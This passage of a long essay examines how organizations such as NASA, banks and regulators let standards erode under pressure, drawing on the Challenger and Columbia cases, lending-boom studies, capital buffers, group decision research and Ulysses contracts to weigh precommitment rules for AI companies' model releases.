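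The claim that managers followed the rules is harder to accept in full. Mulloy read the launch constraint more loosely than Marshall's definition allowed. NASA also required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but managers at that level apparently never heard of this one. The House Committee on Science and Technology thought Marshall's shuttle projects director might have violated a directive by not reporting the teleconference. Still, people who have watched colleagues stretch a rule for years may not feel they are breaking it when they do the same.

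The House committee also rejected the Commission's emphasis on poor communication. It concluded that the fundamental problem was years of poor technical decisions by senior people who had the information they needed. This finding favours Vaughan's explanation over one based on errors made on a single night, although schedule pressure may explain why nobody stopped the flights for long enough to redesign the joint.

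The value of precommitment depends on which explanation carries more weight. If go fever spoiled the managers' judgment in the last days before the launch, they could have written a sound rule in December. But if Vaughan is right, even a rule written calmly in December would have allowed the damage they had already come to accept.

### Columbia

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to treat these strikes as a tolerable risk.

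The board that investigated the *Columbia* accident saw the same pattern as in *Challenger*. According to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), the board argued that a history of decisions by politicians, engineers and managers had produced both disasters, and that poor communication between levels of NASA had made matters worse. But Vaughan wrote most of the chapter that makes this argument, so it isn't an independent test of her theory.

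Both cases also start from a disaster, which makes accepted anomalies look more predictive of disaster than they are. Before shuttle flights resumed in 1988, Aldrich approved more than 400 safety changes. Many addressed known problems, including some that NASA had waived for the first flights and meant to fix later. So most accepted anomalies had not destroyed a shuttle. Still, *Columbia* shows that extensive safety changes after one accident didn't stop managers from getting used to a new danger.

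### Would a temperature limit from 1981 have stopped the launch?

If standards erode over years, a rule has to be set before they start to slip, and even that may not be enough. The 1977 requirement for a backup came before any O-ring had burned, but NASA waived it when the joint no longer complied. The launch constraint of 1985 failed partly because the manager who imposed it also decided what it meant and when to waive it. To protect a crew, a rule also needs a meaning that managers can't change from flight to flight, and someone outside the project should decide on exceptions.

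If NASA had written a minimum booster temperature into its launch criteria in early 1981, before the first flight, it would have had no reason to choose 53°F. That was the temperature of the coldest flight, which took place four years later. Thiokol had test-fired motors at 40, 45 and 49°F without any damage to the rings. The first erosion in flight, in November 1981, occurred at 70°F, so it wouldn't have suggested that cold was the cause either.

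The people who wrote the launch rules could still have adopted a simple rule never to launch in colder conditions than NASA had tested. That would have set a limit of 40°F (4°C). They wouldn't have needed to know how cold affects rubber, but they would have had to specify which temperature the limit applied to. On the morning of the launch, the joints were at about 31°F, and the air at the pad was at 36°F, according to the spaceflight writer Amy Shira Teitel. A 40°F limit on either would have stopped the launch. The same limit on the propellant would not have, because the huge mass of fuel was still at 55°F.

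On January 27, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, asked how NASA could launch below 40°F when, as he understood it, the motor was qualified only for 40 to 90°F. Mulloy replied that the range referred to the propellant's average temperature. McDonald thought this was absurd because a motor could sit in extreme cold for hours before its propellant cooled by more than a few degrees.

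NASA required an air temperature of at least 31°F at launch, and the weather met that limit. Aldrich still can't explain why nobody asked whether the limit was adequate after a night at 23°F or below.

A 40°F limit on the joints would have caused few delays, since none of the 24 earlier flights had been colder than 53°F. The limit might even have been too lenient, because Thiokol fired its test motors horizontally and workers smoothed the putty beforehand, which they couldn't do on a shuttle.

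Managers might have waived the limit, as they had waived others. Gene Thomas, the launch director, told the Rogers Commission that NASA wouldn't have launched below 53°F if that figure had been in the launch criteria. He was speaking in hindsight, but NASA had obeyed its wind limit the day before the launch. Aldrich did go ahead when conditions at sea, where ships had to recover the boosters, were outside the limits, but that criterion was only advisory.

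Even a limit that managers could waive would probably have helped. Mulloy testified that he hadn't told Aldrich about Thiokol's objections because the launch violated no criterion and so needed no waiver. A waiver request would have brought the objections to Aldrich, who is certain the launch would not have gone ahead if his team had discussed them.

By 1986, after a few winter delays, managers might also have met on a quiet day and lowered the limit to 30°F, citing two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at that temperature. Mulloy relied on the same tests the night before the launch, although neither used a real joint. In Thiokol's 1985 tests at 50°F, by contrast, a ring that had lost contact with the metal hadn't regained it after ten minutes. A rule that let NASA lower the limit only after firing a complete motor at the new temperature would have kept managers from choosing the test they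 preferred.

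## How lending standards fall in banking booms

NASA flew with damaged seals for about four years before one of them destroyed a shuttle. Banks can go decades between major crises, so their managers have much longer to forget what a crisis does. Over those years they tend to lend to weaker borrowers on easier terms. This can happen even when they aren't tired, rushed or excited, so a month of rest wouldn't restore their standards.

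### Disaster myopia

In *Disaster Myopia in International Banking*, Guttentag and Herring (1986) define disaster myopia as a systematic tendency to underestimate the chance of rare, very damaging events. They trace it to two mental shortcuts. People judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, so a crisis seems less likely as the last one recedes. Managers also treat a chance as zero once it looks small enough, because their attention is limited. The result resembles the normalization of deviance at NASA, except that lenders may have had no near misses to get used to.

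Historical records do little to correct the error, because an economy may change a great deal between crises. If a plain floods about once every 25 years, several centuries of records give a good estimate of the risk, since the land and climate barely change. By the 1970s, four decades had passed since the last wave of defaults by foreign countries, and most of the bankers who remembered it had gone. Bankers who had read about it could tell themselves that the International Monetary Fund, founded since then, had made the 1930s irrelevant.

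A lender who lowers its estimate of the chance of a crisis may be reasoning correctly. Guttentag and Herring acknowledge in a footnote that when crises are very rare, someone who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability will lower her estimate as calm years pass. If the true chance is 4 percent a year, forty years will pass without a crisis about one time in five, and a lender who knew only those forty years would reasonably guess too low. They also concede that nobody can prove a bank took too much risk, even after a crisis, because nobody knows what the true chance was. They therefore look for symptoms, such as a bank that hasn't gathered the figures it would need to judge its exposure.

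Such symptoms were easy to find before the debt crisis of August 1982. Banks routinely lent to countries without adequate data on what those countries already owed. By December 1982, nine large American banks had claims on Brazil averaging 49 percent of their capital and claims on Mexico averaging 45 percent. Guttentag and Herring cite a study that used interest rates to infer how likely lenders thought default was in five Latin American countries between 1976 and 1980. The inferred chance fell for Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay and rose significantly only for Venezuela. All five countries had trouble paying in the 1980s.

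The bankers also believed they could get their money back before a crisis. They made short-term loans, expecting to notice trouble early and refuse to renew them. One well-informed bank can do this, but a country can't repay all its lenders at once, so when several banks try to leave, they cause the crisis themselves.

This account relies less on hindsight than most, because Guttentag and Herring had warned in 1980 that a shock was becoming more likely. They also warned in the 1986 essay of a run on the short-term borrowing that large banks depended on. Such a run came 21 years later, in 2007, so the warning would have been little help to a bank deciding what to charge in 1990.

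### Why careful lenders lose business

Suppose a crisis has a 4 percent chance of happening in any year and would cost a bank $50 of every $100 it has lent. The average loss is $2 a year per $100 lent. If the bank's other costs are $5, it has to charge $7 to break even. A rival that puts the chance of a crisis at 1 percent allows only 50 cents for it and charges $5.50. Borrowers go to the rival, which covers its costs every year until a crisis happens. The chance of going ten years without a crisis is about two in three.

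The careful bank's managers are right about the risk, but they can't prove it. They can give up the business, perhaps for a decade, or they can match the price of $5.50 and expect to lose $1.50 a year on each loan. If they match it, they do so knowing the risk, because a competitor has misjudged it. Training them to recognize disaster myopia would achieve nothing, and their bank would lose customers if it alone adopted a strict rule. An AI company that runs a long safety test while its rivals skip theirs has the same problem if customers can't tell the difference.

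New lenders add to the pressure. An average of 66 financial institutions a year entered the international loan market for the first time between 1973 and 1980. Guttentag and Herring cite a survey in which 70 percent of banks rated aggressive pricing by lenders seeking to enter new markets as a very important reason for shrinking margins.

In some markets, sceptics can't push prices down. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Herring explains booms in commercial property this way. Investors have no organized way to bet on a fall in prices, and new buildings can take two to eight years to appear. Until they do, optimists largely determine the price.

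### Evidence from mortgages and bank shares

American mortgage lending before the 2007–2008 crisis offers some evidence that competition lowers standards. Dell'Ariccia, Laeven and Igan (2008), in *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, compared parts of the country and found that standards fell further where lending and house prices had risen more. When large new lenders entered an area, the banks already there relaxed their standards. This is what the loan-pricing example predicts, although new lenders may also have picked areas where standards were about to fall for other reasons.

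The journal version, *Credit booms and lending standards*, puts more weight on demand. Lenders turned down a smaller share of applicants in areas where demand for credit had grown faster. Better applicants could explain that, but they would less easily explain why lenders in those areas also paid less attention to the size of a loan relative to the applicant's income. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for house prices and for securitization, in which lenders bundle mortgages and sell investors the right to the payments.

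The 2008 version found that standards fell further where lenders securitized more of their mortgages. A lender that intends to sell a loan has less reason to care whether the borrower repays it, so these findings don't show that the lenders made an error.

Shareholders are a better test of error because they bear the losses when a bank fails. In *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk* (2017), Baron and Xiong studied bank shares in 20 developed economies from 1920 to 2012. They measured credit booms by the growth of bank lending relative to the economy over the previous three years, and defined a crash as any quarter in which bank shares did more than 30 percent worse than a safe investment.

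The usual chance of at least one crash in bank shares within three years was 19.3 percent, and a boom one standard deviation above average raised it by 5.4 percentage points. Average returns were also lower after booms, which suggests that investors did not foresee the added risk. If they had, they would have paid less for the shares and earned more on average as compensation. After the largest booms, those above the 95th percentile of a country's own past, the average three-year log return on bank shares was 37.3 percentage points below that of a safe investment, which means the shares typically fell about 31 percent behind.

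Baron and Xiong conclude that shareholders were too optimistic and neglected the danger of a crash. A greater appetite for risk can't explain a result this bad. An investor who enjoys risk might accept little or no reward for it, but few would keep shares they expected to do much worse than a safe investment when they could sell at any time. The losses also appear in data from 1950 to 2003, so they don't depend on the Great Depression or the 2007–2008 crisis.

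However, the figure for the largest booms rests on only 19 separate three-year periods. Investors in 1925 also didn't have a century of data from 20 countries. They could read about the growth of bank lending in annual reports and the financial press, but they may not have known what usually followed it. If so, their problem was ignorance rather than forgetting, though a rule written by someone better informed could help with either.

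### Explanations that need no error

Bankers can lower their standards even when they judge the risk correctly. In the loan-pricing example, suppose a bank expects the government to cover half its losses in a crisis. Its own average loss falls from $2 to $1, so it can charge $6 and still break even. Guttentag and Herring add that banks have reason to take the same risks as one another, because a government can let one bank fail more easily than all of them.

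Bank rescues protect creditors more than shareholders. When depositors rushed to withdraw their money from Continental Illinois in 1984, US authorities guaranteed all its depositors and general creditors, but its shareholders and managers lost heavily. Expected rescues can therefore explain why creditors lend to a reckless bank at low interest rates much better than why investors buy its shares.

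Pay can have a similar effect. If a loan officer's bonus depends on this year's lending and she expects to work elsewhere in five years, she gains little by investigating a crisis that may be twenty years away. As lending grows, the officers who bring in revenue gain influence over policy, while the staff who are supposed to limit risk lose it.

Raghuram Rajan's 1994 model adds managers' concern for their reputations. Outsiders can't see the quality of a bank's loans, so they judge its managers by current earnings. A manager may know all along that some of her loans are bad, but she can hide them for a while by lending more to struggling borrowers or easing their terms. If she stops while other banks are reporting profits, she has to report a loss and outsiders will blame her for it. Once a downturn hurts all the banks, a loss is weaker evidence of poor management, so she and her competitors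 tighten their standards together.

In a 2006 model by Giovanni Dell'Ariccia and Robert Marquez, each bank knows things about its own customers that other banks don't. When a stranger applies for a loan, the bank screens him carefully, for instance by demanding collateral, because another bank may already have examined and rejected him. In a boom, many applicants are new to every bank, so a stranger is less likely to have been rejected elsewhere. Screening then becomes less worthwhile, and a bank that drops it can attract customers. Each bank's decision makes sense, but together the banks lend to more people who won't repay. The model fits the lower rejection rates in areas where demand for mortgages grew quickly.

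These explanations call for different remedies. Delaying bonuses for years would help restrain a loan officer who knows the loans are risky but expects to leave before they fail. It would have little effect on one who believes the loans are safe, since she would expect to collect the bonus anyway.

### What mortgage managers did with their own houses

What bankers did with their own money can show what they believed. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined how people who worked in mortgage securitization bought and sold their own homes. If these people knew that house prices were about to collapse, they had good reason to sell their houses, or at least not to buy more.

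Cheng and colleagues drew 400 mid-level managers, mostly vice presidents and managing directors, from the registration list for the industry's main conference in January 2006. They used public records to trace the homes each person bought and sold from 2000 to 2010. For comparison, they chose 400 analysts who covered large companies other than housebuilders, and 400 lawyers who didn't specialize in property. The analysts worked for similar financial firms, and their incomes had also risen during the boom. This matters because a big bonus can lead someone to buy a second home whatever she thinks of the market.

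The managers didn't sell early. In 2006 they sold 3.0 homes per 100 homeowners without replacing them, compared with 4.0 for the analysts and 1.9 for the lawyers. They didn't hold back from buying either. The table shows how often people who already owned a home bought another or moved to a more expensive one in 2005, near the top of the market.

| Group | Purchases per 100 homeowners, 2005 |
|---|---|
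| Securitization managers | 12.1 |
| Equity analysts | 7.0 |
| Lawyers | 8.2 |

After adjustment for age and already owning several homes, the gap in purchases between managers and analysts is statistically significant, but the gap between managers and lawyers is not. The gap between managers and analysts was wider in Southern California than in New York, although the Californian boom was larger and its dangers should have been easier to see.

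Their trading also cost them money. Cheng and colleagues compared each person's results with what they would have earned by keeping the homes they owned in 2000. On this measure the managers did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts. Managers at firms that issued mortgage securities did about 6 points worse than managers at firms that bought them. One would expect the opposite if the issuers had known the market was about to collapse and were passing the losses on to their customers.

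The managers may have been counting on their pay as well as on house prices. Among those who bought homes, average income rose from about $246,000 in 2000–2003 to $339,000 in 2004–2006. Between 2007 and 2009, they sold many of the homes they had bought in the boom, which suggests they had expected the high pay to last.

This is good evidence that the typical manager didn't foresee a general collapse in house prices. It is much weaker evidence about whether managers knew that the loans they were selling were bad. The managers weren't subprime borrowers (people with poor credit records) themselves, and one could have expected many such borrowers to default but prices in her own suburb to hold. The researchers also couldn't see whether anyone had hedged by betting against housing shares, though such bets were costly and would have tracked the value of a particular house poorly. And because the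 result is an average over 400 people, a few of them may still have known.

The test doesn't show why the managers were wrong, either. Bad incentives could have produced their sincere belief, since someone whose income depends on selling mortgage securities has a motive to believe in them. Or perhaps nobody could have identified the bubble from the information available. In a draft with almost the same title, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) found some reason to doubt this second explanation, because real estate lawyers did better with their own homes than the managers did. They took the draft's findings as casting doubt on the view that Wall Street knowingly ignored the risks. In the published version, they are more cautious and say that mistaken beliefs and bad incentives can reinforce each other.

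These managers bought even though they already stood to lose from a fall in house prices, which casts doubt on the common proposal to curb recklessness by making managers share the losses. Baron and Xiong reach a similar view about shareholders. If a bank's shareholders don't see the danger, giving them more control over its managers won't make it safer.

### The countercyclical capital buffer

Bankers have long tried to guard against becoming less cautious by writing lending rules in advance. In the fourteenth century, Edward III of England defaulted on his debts and ruined the three leading banks of Florence. The Medici remembered this, and in the next century the agreements that set up their branches strictly banned lending to rulers. But they began to make exceptions, and eventually lent heavily to Charles the Bold and Edward IV of England, whose defaults helped bring about the bank's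 decline.

A government supervisor has no customers to lose, but may share the bankers' optimism. Guttentag and Herring found that American supervisors began pressing banks to measure and face their exposure to foreign countries only after it had become very large. Extra capital requirements for such lending came after the 1982 crisis, when bankers were already frightened and least needed restraint, and mostly applied to loans to countries already in trouble.

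The countercyclical capital buffer is meant to fix this. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, agreed on it in 2010, while memories of the last crisis were fresh. Capital is money from shareholders and past profits, which can absorb losses before a bank's creditors lose anything. In a boom, national authorities require banks to hold more of it. When trouble comes, they lift this extra requirement so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

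Authorities set the buffer partly by formula, comparing the ratio of private credit to national income with its long-run trend. Under the Basel guide, the buffer is zero while the ratio is less than 2 percentage points above trend, then rises linearly to 2.5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets (its assets, with riskier ones counting for more) when the gap reaches 10 points. Baron and Xiong's results support using the quantity of credit, since market prices don't reflect the danger until it is too late. But in their data credit growth explains only about 13 percent of the variation in bank shares' returns over the next three years, so a trigger based on it will give false alarms and miss some crises. A long boom also raises the trend, which makes the latest lending look more normal than it is.

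Authorities can set a rate above or below the guide if they think the signal is misleading. They normally give banks up to a year's notice of an increase but can cut the rate at once. Discretion to depart from the guide is sensible because the signal is rough, but it requires officials to judge whether a boom is dangerous while it is still under way and banks are objecting. Disaster myopia would lead them to underestimate the danger.

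Experience in the decade after 2010 suggests that many officials waited. The Federal Reserve kept the American buffer rate at zero throughout the long expansion after the financial crisis, so it had no such buffer to release when the pandemic began in March 2020. Most other countries were in the same position. The Bank of England announced a rate of 0.5 percent in early 2016 but withdrew it that July, before it took effect, after the vote to leave the European Union. It later raised the rate to 1 percent, which it was able to cut to zero in March 2020. A low rate doesn't prove that officials were shortsighted, because credit in many countries was still below trend after the crisis and the guide itself suggested zero.

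A buffer might not stop a boom either. If capital costs a bank 8 percentage points a year more than borrowed money, holding another 2.5 percent adds about 20 cents to the yearly cost of a $100 loan, much less than the $1.50 by which the myopic bank undercharged in the earlier example. Banks may also meet a requirement without becoming safer. When American supervisors raised capital requirements in 1985, many banks sold their headquarters buildings, which increased their capital on paper but not their ability to bear losses.

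The design does help with competition, because it applies to all the banks lending in a country. Under the Basel agreement, a foreign bank's home supervisor should apply the host country's rate, up to 2.5 percent, to the bank's loans there, so banks in a careful country are less likely to lose business to banks from a lax one. An AI developer's voluntary release policy doesn't bind its competitors, so it doesn't protect the developer from losing business to less careful ones.

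Some authorities have since made holding a buffer the default. Britain now aims for a buffer rate of about 2 percent when risks are neither high nor low, and reached that level in July 2023. Officials no longer have to prove that a boom is dangerous before banks build up the buffer, and anyone who wants a lower rate in a calm year has to argue for it.

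## Whether findings about individuals apply to organizations

Unlike a person, a company has no body to be affected by hunger, arousal or a racing heart. It may take weeks to decide on a release, while the proposal passes through engineers, lawyers, safety staff and executives. Most of them are no more agitated than on any other working day, and those who are can sleep before the next meeting. So even if launch pressure harms some people's judgment, it may not harm the company's decision.

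Kocher, Praxmarer and Sutter (2024), in *Team Decision Making*, note that committees, boards and work teams make most decisions in organizations, although economists usually model one person deciding alone. Charness and Sutter (2012), in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, conclude that groups often choose differently from individuals, so a model of one person may not describe how an organization decides.

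### Where groups do better and worse

Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which two to five people have to agree on an answer. One task describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. According to Conversable Economist's *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals* (2012), 85 percent of individuals in early research chose the second, but groups of two or three made this mistake less often.

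*Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) reviews 25 years of research comparing groups with individuals. In one experiment, discussion reduced overconfidence by 24 percent. In others, groups made fewer errors when revising their beliefs in light of new evidence, and chose investments with higher expected returns and less risk. Groups aren't necessarily slow, either. Charness and Sutter report in *Suggested further reading* that, in an experiment simulating a central bank's decisions, groups gathered no more information than individuals before acting and made better decisions.

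Groups most clearly outperform individuals when a member who finds the right answer can show the others that it is right. Someone who sees the mistake in the Linda problem can explain it in a sentence. In launch week, a manager who thinks a model is dangerous usually can't prove it, and a colleague who thinks it is safe usually can't prove that either.

Groups also learn faster from feedback. In a "beauty contest" game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to, say, two-thirds of the average wins. Groups did no better than individuals in the first round, but they adapted faster after seeing the results. An AI company benefits much less from this because its feedback is rare and slow.

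Averaging several people's estimates removes errors only if the errors differ. Suppose the true chance that an unfinished test will find a problem is 10 percent. If half the managers guess 5 percent and half guess 15, their average will be right. If an approaching launch date lowers everyone's guess to 5 percent, the average will be 5 percent too. Discussion may even strengthen a shared leaning, which psychologists call group polarization. Managers who slightly favour release may firmly favour it after discussing it, though a slightly cautious group may become more cautious.

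Groups can also find it harder than individuals do to abandon a failing project. Kugler and colleagues describe an experiment by Whyte, who told people they had already spent a great deal on such a project and that spending more might rescue it but would probably make matters worse. Groups chose to continue more often than individuals did. Developers who have spent a year building a model face a similar temptation, although the model's commercial prospects may be much better.

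Kugler and colleagues also count auctions among the settings where groups do worse, but the evidence is weak. Charness and Sutter report that in one of the cited experiments, groups and individuals overbid about equally, and winning groups overbid more in only one of four versions. In another, groups lost money more often, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Groups made better bids than individuals in a simulated company takeover. On simple gambles, groups were more cautious than individuals in some experiments, less cautious in one and no different in another. Being in a group therefore doesn't reliably push people towards release or away from it.

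Martin Kocher and Matthias Sutter tested time pressure in the beauty contest, a number-guessing game. Players earned less under a tight time limit than under a loose one. But when the payoff also fell with each second, players under the tight limit decided much faster without deciding worse. In a passage quoted by Decision Science News, Kocher and Sutter suspect that the chance of more money made people concentrate harder. A launch bonus might have the same effect on managers reading a report, but concentrating harder would not let anyone finish a ten-day test in five days.

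When economists say that groups decide better, they often mean that groups serve their own interests better. In one experiment, people could give part of a sum of money to a stranger who had no say, and groups of three gave almost 40 percent less than individuals. Groups also cooperate less in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Kugler and colleagues report several explanations: members reassure one another that selfishness is acceptable, they expect the other group to be greedy, and no single member has to take the blame. A company could therefore use meetings to correct every mistake in its managers' reasoning and still release a system that endangers outsiders.

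### How pressure could still change the outcome

Pressure on a few people would be enough to distort an organization's decision if those people control it. Suppose five managers vote, and one is so excited that she will vote for release whatever the evidence. Her vote changes the result only if the other four split evenly, which happens about 15 percent of the time if each of them independently has a 20 percent chance of favouring release. If she is the chief executive and decides alone, the organization will always release.

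In laboratory groups, one member can have more influence than a single vote. In a prisoner's dilemma experiment by Morgan and Tindale, a lone member who wanted to betray the other side persuaded the group to do so in more than half of cases. In a bargaining experiment, the most competitive member's preference was the best predictor of the group's offer. But in an experiment on giving money away, the more generous member of each pair had more influence. These experiments show that a determined person can sway a group. None of the experimenters made a member excited, however, so the results don't show whether excitement makes people determined in this way. Concentrated authority is also not necessarily harmful in itself. In an investment experiment by Sutter, people who decided on behalf of a group made much the same choices as groups did.

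A company may also put people who favour release in charge. It may promote managers who launch on time and pay them bonuses, much as loan officers who bring in revenue gain influence in a lending boom. This can affect the decision even if nobody is in a hot state. Laboratory experiments offer little evidence about it, because they usually give all members of a group the same stake and nobody earns a promotion. In one exception, people chose whether to decide alone or join a group. The less able tended to join groups, yet the groups still learned faster than individuals. That experiment involved selection by ability rather than by eagerness to launch.

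Shared rewards can weaken checking too. *Effort and Performance* reports that people who shared a group's payoff but couldn't communicate reduced their effort, while groups that could talk did as well as their best member would have done alone. Reviewers who hold company shares and each sign a separate form might leave the hard checking to one another, and a joint meeting would help prevent this.

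The way a company promotes and pays people weakens the case for early rules in one respect. If it has promoted enthusiasts for years, the managers who write its release rule well before a launch will be enthusiasts too. They may write a better rule than they would in launch week, because less money is at stake, but they will still lack the caution that the company has failed to reward.

Information can also get lost before it reaches the person who decides. Kugler and colleagues report that groups spend their time discussing facts that most members already know, and consider members more competent when they repeat those facts. Suppose four managers all know the same three reasons to release a model, and each also knows a different reason to wait. Together they have four reasons to wait and three to release, but each manager knows only one of the reasons to wait. If they discuss only the reasons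 they all know, they will release the model even though none of them misjudged the facts she had.

These groups sat around one table or shared a computer chat, so the experiments don't show what happens when a warning has to pass through several levels of management. A modest effect on each manager could compound across levels into a large one for the company. If each of three managers passes on a doubtful warning 80 percent of the time, it reaches the top 51 percent of the time. If a busy launch week lowers each manager's figure to 70 percent, the warning reaches the top 34 percent of the time. NASA's top shuttle managers never heard Thiokol's objections to launching *Challenger*, though this is a single case and pressure may have had little to do with it. A rule could require written objections to go straight to whoever signs the release.

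### Consistent members, inconsistent group

A group may abandon its plans even if all its members are calm, well informed and consistent. Jackson and Yariv (2011) show this in *Collective Dynamic Choice* with two people, Constantine and Patience, who share whatever they choose and decide by adding up their valuations. Constantine values a benefit half as much if it comes a day later, while Patience values it 80 percent as much. They can have 10 units each on one day or 15 units each on the next.

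| Option, valued today | Constantine | Patience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 today | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 15 tomorrow | 7.5 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 10 tomorrow | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| 15 the day after | 3.75 | 9.6 | 13.35 |

If the earlier benefit is available today, they take it, because their combined valuations favor it by 20 to 19.5. If both benefits are a day further off, they plan to wait for the larger, later one, by 13.35 to 13. Once that day has passed, their combined valuations are again 20 and 19.5, and they abandon the plan. Constantine always prefers the earlier benefit and Patience the later one, but his valuations shrink faster with delay, so she has more influence over distant plans than over immediate choices.

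The same example works with months instead of days, if an early release is worth 10 and a release after further tests is worth 15. Managers who decided by adding up their valuations would plan in January to run the tests, then choose the early release in launch week. An observer might well blame the change on launch pressure.

Jackson and Yariv prove that if members of a group discount the future differently, any method of combining their preferences will be inconsistent over time unless it follows one member alone or overrides a choice on which everyone agrees. Adding up the members' valuations always produces a bias towards the present. They conclude that such groups will reverse their decisions unless they use commitment devices. In their laboratory experiment, people chose on behalf of others with different discount rates. Three-quarters showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than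 2 percent were consistent over time.

A company run by one consistent person avoids this problem but is the most exposed to that person's excitement. A simple majority vote between the two dates would also avoid it, because nobody changes sides. With three or more plans, however, a majority may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the result depends on the order of the votes.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that the reversal happens only because the group resets its members to equal weight each day. Suppose that on the second day Constantine's valuation counts for 0.5 and Patience's for 0.8, the weights they each gave that day when they made the plan. The totals are again 13 and 13.35, so they wait. But if the weights keep changing in this way, Constantine has less than 1 percent of Patience's influence after ten days.

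Millner and Heal defend such shifting weights with a story about twins who inherit a fortune and divide it equally. Ada spends her half on a wild life while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who weighs their interests afresh would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada, which most people would think unfair. Millner and Heal also cite data on household spending that fit shifting weights fairly well. They point out that Jackson and Yariv's subjects each chose between fixed plans once and were never asked to reconsider later, so the experiment didn't observe anyone abandoning a plan.

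Millner and Heal think fresh weighting is the more realistic assumption when successive groups of people make the decisions, since past managers no longer have a voice. Companies fall somewhere between that case and a group whose members never change, because some managers stay for years and others leave. A manager who lost the argument in January can usually make it again in launch week with as much authority as before. A rule adopted in January would preserve the balance of influence managers had then. Jackson and Yariv's result therefore gives an organization a reason to bind itself even when no one is in a hot state, but only if managers differ in patience and keep reopening the question.

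### Binding oneself or binding others

Constantine has little reason to want a rule that makes the pair wait. Valued on the first day, it would leave him 1.25 units worse off and Patience 1.6 units better off. In launch week, the rule would hold Constantine to Patience's preference more than it would hold "the group" to its own.

The philosopher Jon Elster came to have a similar doubt about constitutions. Many writers have treated a constitution as a society's way of binding itself, and *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) traces this comparison with individuals back to Spinoza. Elster changed his mind about how far the comparison holds, partly because the historian Jens Arup Seip objected that political actors only ever want to restrain other people. Elster notes that even Ulysses restrained others, by putting wax in his rowers' ears. He calls Seip's claim an overstatement, but finds it more accurate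 than the idea that constitution-makers mainly restrain themselves.

A company's release rule may likewise restrain people other than those who proposed it. A safety team may persuade the board to adopt a rule that restrains the product team, or founders may write one for their successors. Elster (2015) finds that interest and passion, as well as reason, moved the people who wrote constitutions. Even a release rule written in a calm period may reflect one department's wish for a larger budget, or fright at a recent accident.

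Ulysses chose to be tied to the mast, so his story gives people no reason to obey a rule they never accepted. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) asks why a constitutional framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people now. One answer is that people can't act together until they have settled how to decide. This supports rules about who must approve a release and what they must read first, but it gives less support to a rule that forbids a particular release.

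Members may still agree beforehand to a rule that will restrain some of them. Patience gains more from waiting than Constantine loses, so if she can offer him something he values at between 1.25 and 1.6 units, such as more staff for his next project, both are better off with the rule. Managers who don't know which of them will be under most pressure can also accept a limit on themselves in exchange for a limit on their colleagues. They can do this even if they don't believe their own judgment will fail, as long as they think someone else's might. The danger to outsiders can also justify restraining managers who don't agree, as laws do, but Ulysses chose his own restraint, so his example doesn't support that argument.

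It therefore matters who accepted the rule. If the product managers voted for it, the rule resembles self-binding, and they will find it harder to disown. If the safety team got it adopted over the managers' objections, it may last only as long as the team keeps the board's support.

### Which earlier findings carry over

The studies of drug regulators, the shuttle program and banks observed organizations directly, so it doesn't matter for these studies that organizations lack a person's physical response to stress. The extra safety problems among drugs approved in December, whatever their cause, followed decisions that had gone through an agency's procedures. AI companies may differ from these organizations in other ways, but applying the findings to them doesn't require inferring an organization's behaviour from an individual's.

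Findings about appetite, arousal and rivalry apply to an organization only if changes in individuals affect its decisions. The hungry employees in Amsterdam chose for themselves and got the snack they chose. For a similar change of mind to alter a release, it has to occur in someone with the authority to approve it, or in enough people to decide the outcome of a meeting. Findings about too little time are easier to apply to organizations. A person with 15 seconds leaves some of the figures unread, and a company that halves its testing period leaves some of the tests undone, however calm everyone is.

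The sizes of the individual effects don't carry over to organizations at all. A stressful speech made people's choices slightly riskier shortly afterwards, but we can't infer from that how much riskier a company's choice will be after six weeks of meetings. The company could cancel the effect by averaging its members' judgments, or enlarge it through polarization or lost warnings. Mistakes that a colleague can spot and explain at once don't carry over either, since a group will often catch them.

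Individual and organizational problems need different remedies. Making a chief executive wait a day before approving a release might deal with her excitement, but it would do nothing about bonuses, lost warnings or managers who differ in patience.

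## Self-binding and why people bind themselves too weakly

*Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* retells the story of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his pleas until the ship had passed the Sirens, whose songs lured sailors to their deaths. He knew what he would want and how badly, so he could ask for strong enough restraints. People writing a release rule also have to estimate how strongly they will be tempted to break it, and studies of savers and smokers suggest that people often get such estimates wrong.

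### The parts of a Ulysses contract

To write a Ulysses contract, a person has to foresee that she will later want to abandon her present decision. The contract needs a condition that triggers it and a means of holding her to that decision. It also needs a way to release her afterwards, just as Ulysses needed his crew to untie him before he died at the mast.

A rule against releasing a model before a weapons test is complete can have all these parts. It takes effect when the model is finished, a director can hold the managers to it by refusing to sign off, and it stops binding them when the results are in.

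Like Elster, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote about self-binding, but he also studied commitments that people make to influence someone else. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) credits him as the first to explain how giving up options can help a bargainer, because if she can't concede, her opponent may have to. Ulysses's ropes were meant only to change his own behavior, not to influence the Sirens.

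### Psychiatric self-binding directives

During a severe episode of mania or depression, people with bipolar disorder may refuse treatment that they would want when well. Some therefore write a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, in which they consent in advance to hospital admission and treatment and tell clinicians to overrule their later refusal.

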